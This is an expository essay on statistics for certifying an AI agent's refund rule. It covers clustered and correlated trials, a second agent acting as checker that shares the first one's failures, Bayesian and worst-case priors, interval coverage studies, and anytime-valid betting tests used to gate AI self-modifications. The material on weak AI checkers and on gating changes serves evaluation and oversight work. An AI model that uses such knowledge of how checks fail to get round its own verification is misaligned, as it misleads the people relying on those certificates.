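Suppose twenty of the owner's confirmations came from one loyal customer who always gives the right order number. They show that the rule works for this customer but provide very little evidence about whether it will work for a new one. Twenty confirmations from a single afternoon have a similar weakness, because they may involve the same delayed delivery, promotion and state of the agent's memory.

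Survey researchers face this problem when they interview several people in each household, and they measure it with the *design effect*. If n trials come in groups of m, the record is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if a whole group always succeeds or fails together.

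If 300 clean trials come from 60 customers with five requests each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The trials are then equivalent to about 167 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.8%, so the rule no longer qualifies at a tolerance of 1%. The owner would need about 540 clean trials from 108 such customers for it to qualify. With a correlation of 0.5, the twenty confirmations from one buyer would be equivalent to about two independent trials.

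The formula is only a guide here because it corrects the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. In a common model, each customer has their own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, a rule that fails in 1% of cases overall would have no failures in the example's 300 trials about 12% of the time, compared with 4.9% if the trials were independent and 19% using the design effect.

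Estimating ρ is harder, because the owner can't tell whether failures cluster from a run that had none. The owner could estimate it from older refunds, including ones that went wrong, or assume the worst and set it to 1. If ρ is 1, each customer counts once, and 60 customers give a bound of 4.9%.

Checking one randomly chosen request per customer from the start is simpler. But it measures the average failure rate across customers, which gives a customer with thirty requests a year the same weight as a customer with one. If frequent claimants are more likely to cheat, the failure rate per request is higher than this average.

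### When more successes lower confidence

Trials can also be correlated over time. For example, a fault in the agent's memory might make one wrong refund likely to be followed by another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns, the overall probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent when λ equals x, and failures come in bursts when λ is larger.

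Under this model, the probability of n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For a refund rule with a 1% failure rate and λ = 0.5, the chance of 299 clean trials is 22%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. At λ = 1, the second factor equals 1 and every later trial repeats the first result. A system that fails 10% of the time overall then has a 90% chance of a clean run of any length.

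Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require an assessor to know λ. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. One of these beliefs is how likely the tests are to be positively correlated. The method then searches all the detailed priors that fit the stated beliefs and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives.

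Even a very small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples, the system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor does not assume that it could be free of faults. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 0.0047%. If the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound becomes 10%, about 2,000 times higher.

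A system with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests without a failure. A system with a 10% failure rate and perfectly correlated tests has a 90% chance. With a million tests, the first system's chance falls to 0.005%, while the second's stays at 90%. A longer run without failures is therefore stronger evidence for the second system over the first, and past some point more successes reduce confidence in the system being tested. In practice, the second case might be a series of tests that were all too easy, or a checker that never detects a failure.

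If the system might be perfect, confidence never falls during a run without failures, because a run of any length is consistent with perfection, but confidence still has an upper limit. An assessor who begins 70% sure that the system is perfect, with a 1% doubt about correlation, can never get much above 98.6%. A few isolated failures can also help, because they rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty with enough further successes, although each failure makes the necessary testing much longer.

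These are worst cases over every prior that fits the stated beliefs, and the worst prior assigns all the doubt about independence to perfect correlation. The shop's owner may have good reason to reject that extreme, for example if the requests came from unconnected customers and the owner checked each order against the payment records. The result is best read as a reason to collect such evidence before running more trials. A refund rule that depends on a language model reading messages is not plausibly perfect, so the owner cannot rely on the possibility that it is.

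### Agents that fail together

An owner who is tired of looking up orders might have a second AI agent do it. If both agents make the same mistakes, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this happens in 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary program code, rather than a language model, scored both agents, so the scoring could not share their blind spots.

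When both agents ran the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. Some of this overlap could come from the second agent receiving bad work from the first, but the failures also overlapped strongly in other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output.

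Using a different model for the second agent lowered the overlap to about 74% when the model came from the same vendor and 79% when it came from another. The same-vendor model was weaker and often failed alone, which by itself lowers the overlap, so the lower figure is not evidence that the same vendor is the better choice. On a measure that allows for different failure rates, the two replacements did not differ significantly. Both share so many failures with the agent they check that they are poor substitutes for the owner looking up the order.

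Bhardwaj and colleagues also certify groups of agents without assuming that the agents fail independently. They measure how often each agent succeeds and how often pairs or larger sets succeed together. They then compute the lowest chance that all the agents succeed under any pattern of joint failure consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error. For four agents on 717 tasks, the guaranteed minimum was 25% using single agents and pairs, and 41% after adding sets of three. All four agents had succeeded on 53% of the tasks.

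These guarantees still assume independent tasks, though not independent agents. To test whether the tasks were independent, the researchers looked for correlation between successive results and found a largest design effect of 1.148. An effect of that size would raise the number of trials needed for the refund rule from 299 to 344. The effect could easily be larger in a real shop, because programs generated each of the researchers' tasks separately and no customer made a second request.

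They offer another certificate, based on betting, that does not assume independent tasks either. When it tests an unacceptable success rate, it instead assumes that the chance of success on the next task, given all earlier results, never exceeds that rate. Their counterexample shows how clustering violates this condition. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and the result is copied into every line of the record. Each line has a 50% chance of being a success, but half of all such records contain only successes. With their betting strategy, a bet against a 50% success rate passes $20 after eight successes, so the test issues a false certificate half the time instead of at most 5% of the time.

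The loyal buyer's twenty requests are much like that coin. After the first few successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is high, and a betting test will correctly detect this. But the owner wanted to know the failure rate across all customers, and the record covers only one.

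## Bayesian credible bounds and the choice of prior

The bounds so far describe how often a method goes wrong over many rules. An owner who has just seen one rule succeed ten times usually wants to know how likely it is that this rule fails in less than 1% of cases. Bayesian statistics can answer that if the owner first states a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the trials. Combining the prior with the results gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate should seem afterwards. A *credible bound* is a value below which the failure rate lies with a stated probability, according to the posterior.

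### Updating a Beta prior

The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each failure rate p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

A record with k failures in n trials has a probability proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior weight is proportional to the product of the two, which has the same form as the prior with larger exponents:

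Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Updating the prior therefore means adding the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of successes to the second. The posterior does not depend on the order of the results or on the owner's reason for stopping. Its independence from the stopping reason becomes important when people check results as they arrive.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials it becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the failure rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to α gives the credible bound:

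x = 1 − α^(1/(n+1))

For the owner's ten confirmations, the eleventh root of 0.05 is 0.762, so the bound is 23.8%. The exact binomial bound has the same formula with n in place of n + 1, so the uniform prior always needs one fewer clean trial. At a tolerance of 10% it needs 28 instead of 29, and at 1% it needs 298 instead of 299. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note the same difference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, in a calculation about driverless cars where it is one mile in 275 million.

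The exact bound is a quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which is the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one imaginary success. Beta(1, 0) isn't a proper probability distribution because it puts infinite total weight near a failure rate of 100%, so the exact bound resembles one that an extremely pessimistic Bayesian would compute.

The two bounds are close, but only the credible bound gives a probability for this particular rule, and it does so only for someone who accepts the prior.

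### Three priors and ten confirmations

Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior for someone with no information, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. A prior that is uniform over the failure rate is not uniform over its square or its logarithm. Jeffreys constructed his prior to express the same beliefs on any such scale. An owner who distrusts the rule as much as if it had already failed once can use a sceptical prior, Beta(2, 1), which is the uniform prior updated on a single failure.

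| | Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical, Beta(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% credible bound after ten clean trials | 17.1% | 23.8% | 33.9% |
| Probability that the failure rate is at most 1% | 35% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Clean trials needed for 95% probability of at most 1% | 191 | 298 | 471 |

None of these priors would let the owner certify the rule after ten trials. But they give very different probabilities that the rule is good enough, and ten trials are too few to resolve the difference. Much of it exists before any trial, when the chance of a failure rate of at most 1% is 6.4% under Jeffreys' prior, 1% under the uniform prior and 0.01% under the sceptical one. Even the uniform prior, which sounds neutral, has a mean failure rate of 50%, which hardly anyone would expect of a rule inferred from the owner's own decisions.

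A long run of clean trials only partly overcomes the prior's influence on the bound. After 1,000 clean trials, the three bounds are 0.19%, 0.30% and 0.47%. They are close in absolute terms, but the highest is still more than twice the lowest. A clean run rules out high failure rates but provides little evidence for distinguishing among low ones, so the bound still depends on the prior's shape near zero.

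The choice of prior also affects how often bad rules are certified. A rule that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has a 14.7% chance of passing the 191 trials that Jeffreys' prior requires, almost three times the 5% error level. This is consistent with the Bayesian 95%, which means that 95% of the rules with that record will be within the tolerance if failure rates are distributed as the prior describes. An owner who wants to limit every bad rule's chance of passing to 5%, however common such rules are, needs the 299 trials, or the uniform prior's 298, which meet that limit almost exactly.

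### Predicting the next refund and the next hundred

The owner needs a figure other than the bound to predict how often the rule will fail, and there is a simple way to find one under the uniform prior.

Imagine choosing a random point between 0 and 1 to be the failure rate. Then choose another random point for each trial, and count the trial as a failure if its point falls below the first one. This reproduces the uniform prior and the independent trials exactly. A clean run of n trials means that the first point is the lowest of all n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so before any data the chance of n clean trials is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m further successes after n clean trials:

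(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2). If k of the n trials failed, the chance is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*, and it gives the 1 in 12 mentioned earlier for the eleventh refund.

After ten correct trials, the chance under a uniform prior that the next hundred uses are all correct is 11/111, or about 10%. The chance that even the next eleven are all correct is only 50%. For a hundred correct uses, the chance is 30% under Jeffreys' prior and 1% under the sceptical prior.

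The rule has one failure rate, which the owner doesn't know. If the next fifty refunds go well, a low rate becomes more plausible and the fifty after that look safer. Multiplying 11/12 by itself a hundred times ignores this learning, so the result, about 0.02%, is too low an estimate of the chance that all hundred refunds go well.

The same formula gives the chance that a certified rule will make no errors over a given number of future cases. After 299 clean trials, there is a 60% chance that the rule will handle all of the next month's 200 refunds correctly (300/500). For a year's 2,400 refunds the chance is 11%, so even a properly certified rule will probably make at least one wrong approval in that time.

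Engineers use the rule of succession in practice. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives a car in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In one of its simplified examples, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. The observed rate would give the first sensor a failure probability of zero, whereas the rule of succession gives the three sensors failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

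If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the pedestrian is about 11 in a million, compared with 2 in a million using the raw frequencies. Werling and colleagues point out that testing the whole system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming independence, which they justify by the sensors being different types (a camera, a lidar and a radar). The shop could not justify the same assumption for two agents running the same language model.

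### Ignorance, and the record of earlier rules

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. From a record of 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Critics mocked the calculation and overlooked this remark, but it contains the main objection to ignorance priors, which is that they leave out relevant knowledge. The owner knows something about refunds, so a prior that omits that knowledge is the wrong one for this problem.

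*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues for ignorance priors because they let the test results determine the error bars, instead of someone's expectations about a model. An informative prior can give tighter intervals, but only if it is right, and people can rarely show that it is. This matters more for a certificate than for a research estimate, because the person choosing the prior may be the one who wants to stop checking refunds.

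More than one prior can represent ignorance. At a tolerance of 1%, the number of clean trials required to certify a rule differs by 107 between Jeffreys' prior and the uniform prior. A third candidate, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary trials to the data, but its posterior after a clean run isn't a probability distribution, so it gives no bound.

The agent's earlier rules can supply a more informative prior. Suppose the owner has checked many of them at length and found that four in five fail about once in a thousand cases, while the rest fail once in ten. If the refund rule is a typical new rule, the odds that it belongs to the more reliable group start at 4 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. After fifteen clean trials, the odds are above 19 to 1, which is a probability of over 95%.

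Fifteen trials is a twentieth of the 299 the exact test needs, and the saving is legitimate if the description of earlier rules applies to this one. But the saving is sensitive to errors in that description. If bad rules fail in 2% of cases instead of 10%, fifteen clean trials leave only an 84% chance that the rule is good, and the owner needs 82 to reach the same confidence. The earlier rules may also have been easier to get right. An agent's good record on delivery-time rules is little evidence that it can write good refund rules, since some customers asking for refunds are trying to deceive it. And if the owner deleted the worst rules and forgot to count them, the remaining ones will make the agent look better than it is.

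### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

With conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests, an assessor can use such knowledge without inventing the rest of the prior. The assessor needs to state only one belief, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand."

For a clean run, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. Call the stated belief θ, the probability that the failure rate is at most ε. The worst case puts the whole of θ at ε itself, since that is the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the tolerance p0, where a bad rule is hardest to tell from a good one. The probability that the failure rate is within the tolerance is then at least

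θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)ⁿ]

In their worked example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A well-known RAND Corporation study used the classical calculation and found that this would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

Suppose the company designed the car to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and has good grounds for being 90% sure that it succeeded. The odds of success start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 2.11. Each million fatality-free miles multiplies the odds by about 1.011, so the company needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. If it is only 10% sure of its design, the odds start at 1 to 9, and it needs 476 million miles.

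The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the two kinds of confidence mean different things, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The 69 million miles also raise the company's confidence only from 90% to 95%. The rest of that confidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They say that justifying priors strong enough for the safety people want from such cars is still an unsolved problem.

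For the refund rule, let ε be 0.1% and the tolerance 1%. The classical requirement is 299 clean trials.

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The 80% row has the same odds as the pool of earlier rules. Fifteen trials were enough when the owner trusted the pool as a guide to how badly bad rules fail. Without that information, 173 trials are needed. The owner needs fewer trials than the exact test requires only if they are more than about 56% sure that the rule is ten times better than necessary.

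It is easy to miss that the belief must concern a failure rate below the tolerance. If the owner is 90% sure only that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, the method requires 149 trials instead of 83. No amount of testing can certify a failure rate below ε, because the stated belief does not distinguish between rates below that point. If the record contains failures, the method also becomes much more demanding than the others, which affects anyone who hopes to resume testing after a mistake.

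Evidence about an earlier version can also mislead, though less obviously. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that a company updates after the first version has completed the 69 million miles. If the company is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further driving. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version did.

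In the worst case, the 20% probability that the second version is worse falls entirely on the case where the first is almost perfect and the second is barely unacceptable. Clean miles by the first version are very likely in that case, so although they initially help the second version, beyond a certain point more of them increase the testing it needs. With the refund rule's numbers, an owner who rewrites the rule after 83 clean trials would need another 24 if 99% sure that the new wording is no worse, and another 218 if 80% sure.

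Zhao and colleagues explain why an assessor can't simply forget the first version and start again at 69 million miles. That figure depended on direct evidence that the first design met its goal. For the second version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the first, so starting again at 69 million would require fresh grounds for the 90%.

They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, sees ten clean trials and wants to predict losses. The prior that is worst for the certificate puts the other 10% just above a failure rate of 1%, which gives a predicted average failure rate of 0.18%. But a rule that fails in 9.5% of cases would still pass ten trials quite often, and would cause far larger losses afterwards. Putting the 10% there raises the prediction to 0.47%, so the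 first prediction is too optimistic by a factor of more than two, even though it comes from a worst-case prior.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The choice of prior is hard to settle by argument, but anyone can test a method by simulating trials with a known failure rate and counting how often the method's interval contains that rate. Bowyer and colleagues did this for tests of language models. They chose 100 true success rates at random and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100).

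Intervals based on the central limit theorem, which treat an average as normally distributed, did badly. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the credible interval from a uniform prior came close to their nominal levels at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either and consider the exact interval too wide.

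In the main experiment, the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the credible interval assumes, so a 95% interval was mathematically guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. In a uniform distribution, only 1% of success rates are above 99%, which is where the refund rule's rate has to be.

Further experiments used true rates that were either clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. When the true rates were clustered, the credible intervals for small samples were too wide, which errs on the side of caution, and this error faded with more data. No experiment fixed a success rate above 95%, so the results offer little direct evidence about rules that fail once in a hundred cases.

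Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, came closer with a study for evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small tests of AI systems. Arawjo used twelve fixed success rates from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also took small samples from real benchmark results. All intervals were two-sided, with a nominal level of 95%.

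| Interval | Average coverage, 15 simulated results | Average coverage, 15 real results | Lowest coverage for any simulated rate and sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.3% | 89.0% |
| t-interval | 72.2% | 86.1% | 16.6% |

Like the textbook interval, the t-interval shrinks to a single value when no trial fails. A rule that fails in 2% of cases passes fifteen trials without a failure 74% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Averaging over twelve rates, most of them far from 0% and 100%, understates this problem.

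Credible intervals can also miss the true failure rate too often when that rate is near 0 or 1. If a rule fails in 2% of cases and the owner runs ten trials, a single failure raises the lower limit of the two-sided uniform-prior interval to 2.3%, above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens 82% of the time. Consistent with this calculation, one of the Bayesian intervals in Arawjo's simulations had a minimum coverage of 81%.

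For a certificate, though, that kind of miss is harmless, because the interval makes the rule look worse than it is. The owner relies only on the upper limit, which is too low when a bad rule happens to have a clean run. With fifteen clean trials, the one-sided Jeffreys bound is 11.8%, and a rule slightly worse than that has a 15% chance of such a run. The corresponding figures are 17.1% and 6% for the uniform prior, and 18.1% and 5% for the exact test. Jeffreys' good average in the table therefore doesn't make it a safe basis for a certificate. With only ten trials, evalstats would give the owner no figure, because Arawjo set it to report no statistics for fewer than fifteen results.

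## Checking results as they arrive: sequential tests

The exact binomial test assumes that the owner fixes the number of trials beforehand and looks at the result once. But refund requests arrive one at a time, and an owner who checks each of them will almost certainly notice how the rule is doing. The owner would naturally recompute the bound after every refund and stop the first time it reaches the tolerance.

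That invalidates the test. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, which the owner might accept for a first month, the exact test certifies the rule after 29 trials with no failures, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four. If the owner commits to one of these plans, a rule that fails in 10% of cases has at most a 5% chance of passing. An owner who checks after every refund is using all the plans at once, so the same rule can pass by meeting any one of them, and its chance of passing rises above 5%.

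| Trials so far | Chance that a rule with a 10% failure rate has passed |
|---|---|
| 29 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 10.3% |
| 89 | 11.5% |

The chance of wrongly passing a rule keeps rising as long as the owner keeps checking. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), which covers online experiments comparing two versions of a product, gives the limit as 100%. This happens because the observed failure rate fluctuates around the true one, and with enough checks it will at some point fall far enough below the true rate to pass a test with a fixed error level.

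People have long made this mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about it back to William Feller, who noticed it in 1940 in studies of extrasensory perception. The paper also describes a famous experiment on "power posing" whose lead author later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had checked for an effect after about 25 participants, then after 10 more, 7 more and 5 more. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

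Lanotte measured how much repeated checking raises the error rate in simulations of the system that lets an AI propose changes to a monitoring program. A proposal should take effect only if its true success rate is at least 90%. Each simulation had 1,000 runs, and each run applied a fixed-sample exact test repeatedly as results came in, for up to 6,000 results. With a true success rate of 89%, 56 runs wrongly activated the proposal, and at 89.9%, 190 did. The published numbers fit a nominal error level of 2.5%, so repeated checking raised the error rate more than sevenfold at 89.9%. Half of those 190 errors came at the 249th result or later, so ignoring the first hundred results would not have solved the problem.

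### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald designed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for results that arrive one at a time. The owner first names two failure rates, one high enough to reject the rule (here the tolerance of 10%) and one low enough to certify it (say 1%). The owner also chooses two error rates: a 5% chance of certifying a rule that fails in 10% of cases (α), and a 10% chance of not certifying one that fails in 1% (β).

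The test then tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far at the good rate divided by its probability at the bad rate:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each success, multiply it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1.
4. Certify the rule if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 18. Reject it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.105. Otherwise check another refund.

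The upper threshold is 18 because that keeps the chance of certifying a rule with a 10% failure rate to at most 5%. Any record that ends in a certificate is at least 18 times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 10%. By design, such records have a combined probability of 90% at the 1% rate, so their combined probability at the 10% rate is at most 90%/18, which is 5%. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold.

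The owner's ten confirmations raise the ratio to 2.6. After 30 straight successes it reaches 17.4, and the 31st takes it past 18, which certifies the rule. A failure divides the ratio by ten, and it takes about 24 more successes (ln 10 / ln 1.1) to make up the loss. A rule with one failure therefore needs 56 trials to be certified, and a rule with two needs 81. If the first refund is wrong, the ratio drops to 0.1 and the owner rejects the rule immediately. A second failure also leads to rejection unless the rule has at least 25 successes by then.

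Wald's thresholds are slightly approximate because the ratio usually jumps past them instead of landing on them. For the refund rule, we can add up the probabilities of all the records that end in a certificate:

| True failure rate | Chance of certification | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 38 |
| 3% | 68% | 44 |
| 5% | 36% | 39 |
| 10% | 5% | 21 |

The test misses a 1% rule only about 4% of the time, less than half of what the owner allowed.

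In the middle rows, the true rate lies between the two named rates, so neither error rate applies. The chance of certification falls steadily as the true rate rises. Near 4%, the gains from successes and the losses from failures cancel out on average, so the test tends to take longest. Certifying a rule with a true rate of 5% is not an error if the tolerance really is 10%. But an owner whose true tolerance is 5% must name 5% as the bad rate. Naming 10% to shorten the test would let a rule at the edge of the real tolerance pass more than a third of the time.

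How much checking does this save? The closest fixed plan is 46 trials with at most one failure. Under that plan the owner can stop at the second failure, because the rule can no longer pass. A rule that fails 10% of the time then takes 19 trials on average, slightly fewer than with Wald's test. The saving comes with good rules, which take about 45 trials under the fixed plan and 38 under Wald's. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer trials on average at either of the two named rates. (The fixed plan is quicker on bad rules only because it misses more good ones, about 8%.)

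The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance. To test a tolerance of 1% against a good rate of 0.1%, the owner needs 320 clean trials, and each failure adds 254 more.

### Tests as bets

Wald's test still requires the owner to follow both thresholds. The error level of an *anytime-valid test* holds however often the owner checks the results and for whatever reason they stop. Most of these tests work like the imaginary bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use to bound averages.

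The owner again starts with $1 and certifies the rule if the balance reaches 1/α, or $20. If the odds are fair at a 10% failure rate, a winning bet that a refund is correct pays back $1/0.9, or about $1.11, for each dollar staked.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. In a fair game, no method of betting or stopping can raise a player's average final wealth above the starting dollar. Suppose a player betting on a rule with a 10% failure rate had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A player who stopped at $20 would then average more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. If the rule fails more than 10% of the time, the odds are against the player and the chance of reaching $20 is even smaller.

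The owner chooses how much of the money to stake on each refund. Staking all of it every time reproduces the exact binomial test, here with 29 trials, but a single failure leaves nothing. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it.

If the owner stakes half the money each time, a success multiplies it by 1.056 and a failure by 0.5. The owner now needs 56 successes in a row instead of 29, but a failure no longer ends the test. About 13 further successes make up for each failure.

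Wald's test is also a bet. Staking 90% of the money multiplies it by 1.1 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, the same factors as in his likelihood ratio. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a stake exists for any pair of rates. The bet takes 32 clean trials to reach $20, one more than Wald's test, because its higher threshold leaves the owner free to stop or continue at will. Wald could set his threshold at 18 because the owner agrees to give up when the ratio falls to 0.105. An owner who keeps testing anyway has an error level of up to 1/18, or 5.6%.

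| Test at a tolerance of 10% | Trials with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, with the plan fixed in advance | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Stake everything | 29 | never certifies | never certifies |
| Wald's test | 31 | 56 | 81 |
| Stake 90% | 32 | 57 | 82 |
| Stake half | 56 | 70 | 84 |

In the first row the owner must choose one column before starting. In the others, the owner can simply wait and see.

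### Choosing the stake

The best stake depends on how good the rule is. Ramdas and colleagues explain that betting according to the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of the money grow fastest on average. For an expected failure rate p1 and a tolerance p0, this means staking a fraction 1 − p1/p0 of the money. With a tolerance of 10%, the stake is 90% for a rule expected to fail in 1% of cases and 50% for one expected to fail in 5%.

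A wrong guess lengthens the test but never raises the error level. If the rule fails 1% of the time, staking 90% takes about 43 trials on average and staking half takes about 65. If it fails 5% of the time, staking half takes about 180. Staking 90% tends to lose money at that rate, because a failure occurs every 20 trials on average and cancels the gains from 24 successes. The rule might still pass through a lucky start, but otherwise the owner could keep checking refunds indefinitely.

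An owner who has no idea how good the rule is can split the dollar evenly between both bets. The total is never less than half of what the better bet would have made alone, and 37 correct results in a row are enough to certify the rule. Wu and colleagues split the money equally among four stakes, from 10% to 75%, to decide whether an AI system may keep a self-modification. The owner must set the stakes and the shares beforehand, because picking the best bet afterward and reporting only that one would bring back the original problem.

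Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their program's error level in 8,000 simulated series of 500 tasks, with the true success rate exactly at the 80% threshold. For each of six stakes, at most 4.71% of the series were falsely certified. The average time to certification ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 tasks, depending on the stake. Because every certificate in these simulations was false, those averages show how quickly the errors happened and are little guide to how long a good agent would have to wait. They are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a bad stake can make certification take 28 times as long.

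In another check, the program issued a certificate at the 14th task, and the certificate stayed in force even after the researchers fed the program 340 failures in a row. This is statistically correct, because the 5% covers the chance of ever reaching the threshold, and later failures don't change the fact that it was reached. In practice, though, a shop owner who sees even a few wrong refunds in a row should suspect that something has changed and withdraw the rule, even if the certificate is still in force.

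*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the half stake for a closely related decision. It tests changes that an AI agent makes to its own instructions by trying the old and new versions on the same problems and counting only the problems that exactly one version solves. If the new version is no better, it has at most an even chance of being the one that solves each counted problem, so the bet is at even odds. A win for the new version multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Eight straight wins are enough to reach $20.

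ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the usual practice of keeping any change that raises the score on a small set of problems, in this case 40. The proposed changes included one real improvement among many useless edits. With the usual practice, 30% to 42% of the changes the agent kept did not help. With the betting test, the agent kept only the real improvement in all five repetitions, though five is a small number. The 5% limit also applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that proposes hundreds would still be likely to keep some bad ones.

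### Confidence sequences

A bet against 10% only tests whether the failure rate is below 10%. The owner may prefer a *confidence sequence*, which gives an upper bound after each trial, like the exact bound, but remains valid however often the owner checks it. With 95% probability, every bound in the sequence is at or above the true failure rate, from the first trial to the last.

To compute the bound, the owner imagines a separate betting game against each possible failure rate, all played on the same refunds. Once the balance in a game reaches $20, the owner rules out that game's failure rate. The bound at any moment is the highest rate not yet ruled out.

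With half stakes, ten clean trials give a bound of 41%, compared with 25.9% from the exact test. After 100 clean trials, the bound is 5.7%, compared with 2.95%. If the next refund is wrong, the exact bound rises to 4.6%, but the sequential bound stays at 5.7% because rates already ruled out stay ruled out. The sequential bound is up to twice as high because it lets the owner check the results after every trial. The owner can even choose the tolerance after seeing the results, because the chance that any bound in the sequence is wrong is at most 5%.

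### Spending the error level

An older way to look more than once is to keep the exact test and divide the 5% among the looks. If an owner plans two looks and allows 2.5% for each, the total chance of false certification can't exceed 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the owner certifies the rule after 36 trials if none failed, or otherwise after 54 trials if no more than one failed.

That plan is a little stricter than necessary, since a bad rule that passes the first look would often have passed the second as well. Counting the possible records exactly lets us look after 33 and 50 trials, with a total error of 4.98%. A rule that fails 1% of the time passes this plan 92% of the time and takes about 38 trials on average. Two looks therefore give most of the benefit of Wald's test and are much easier to explain to a shopkeeper.

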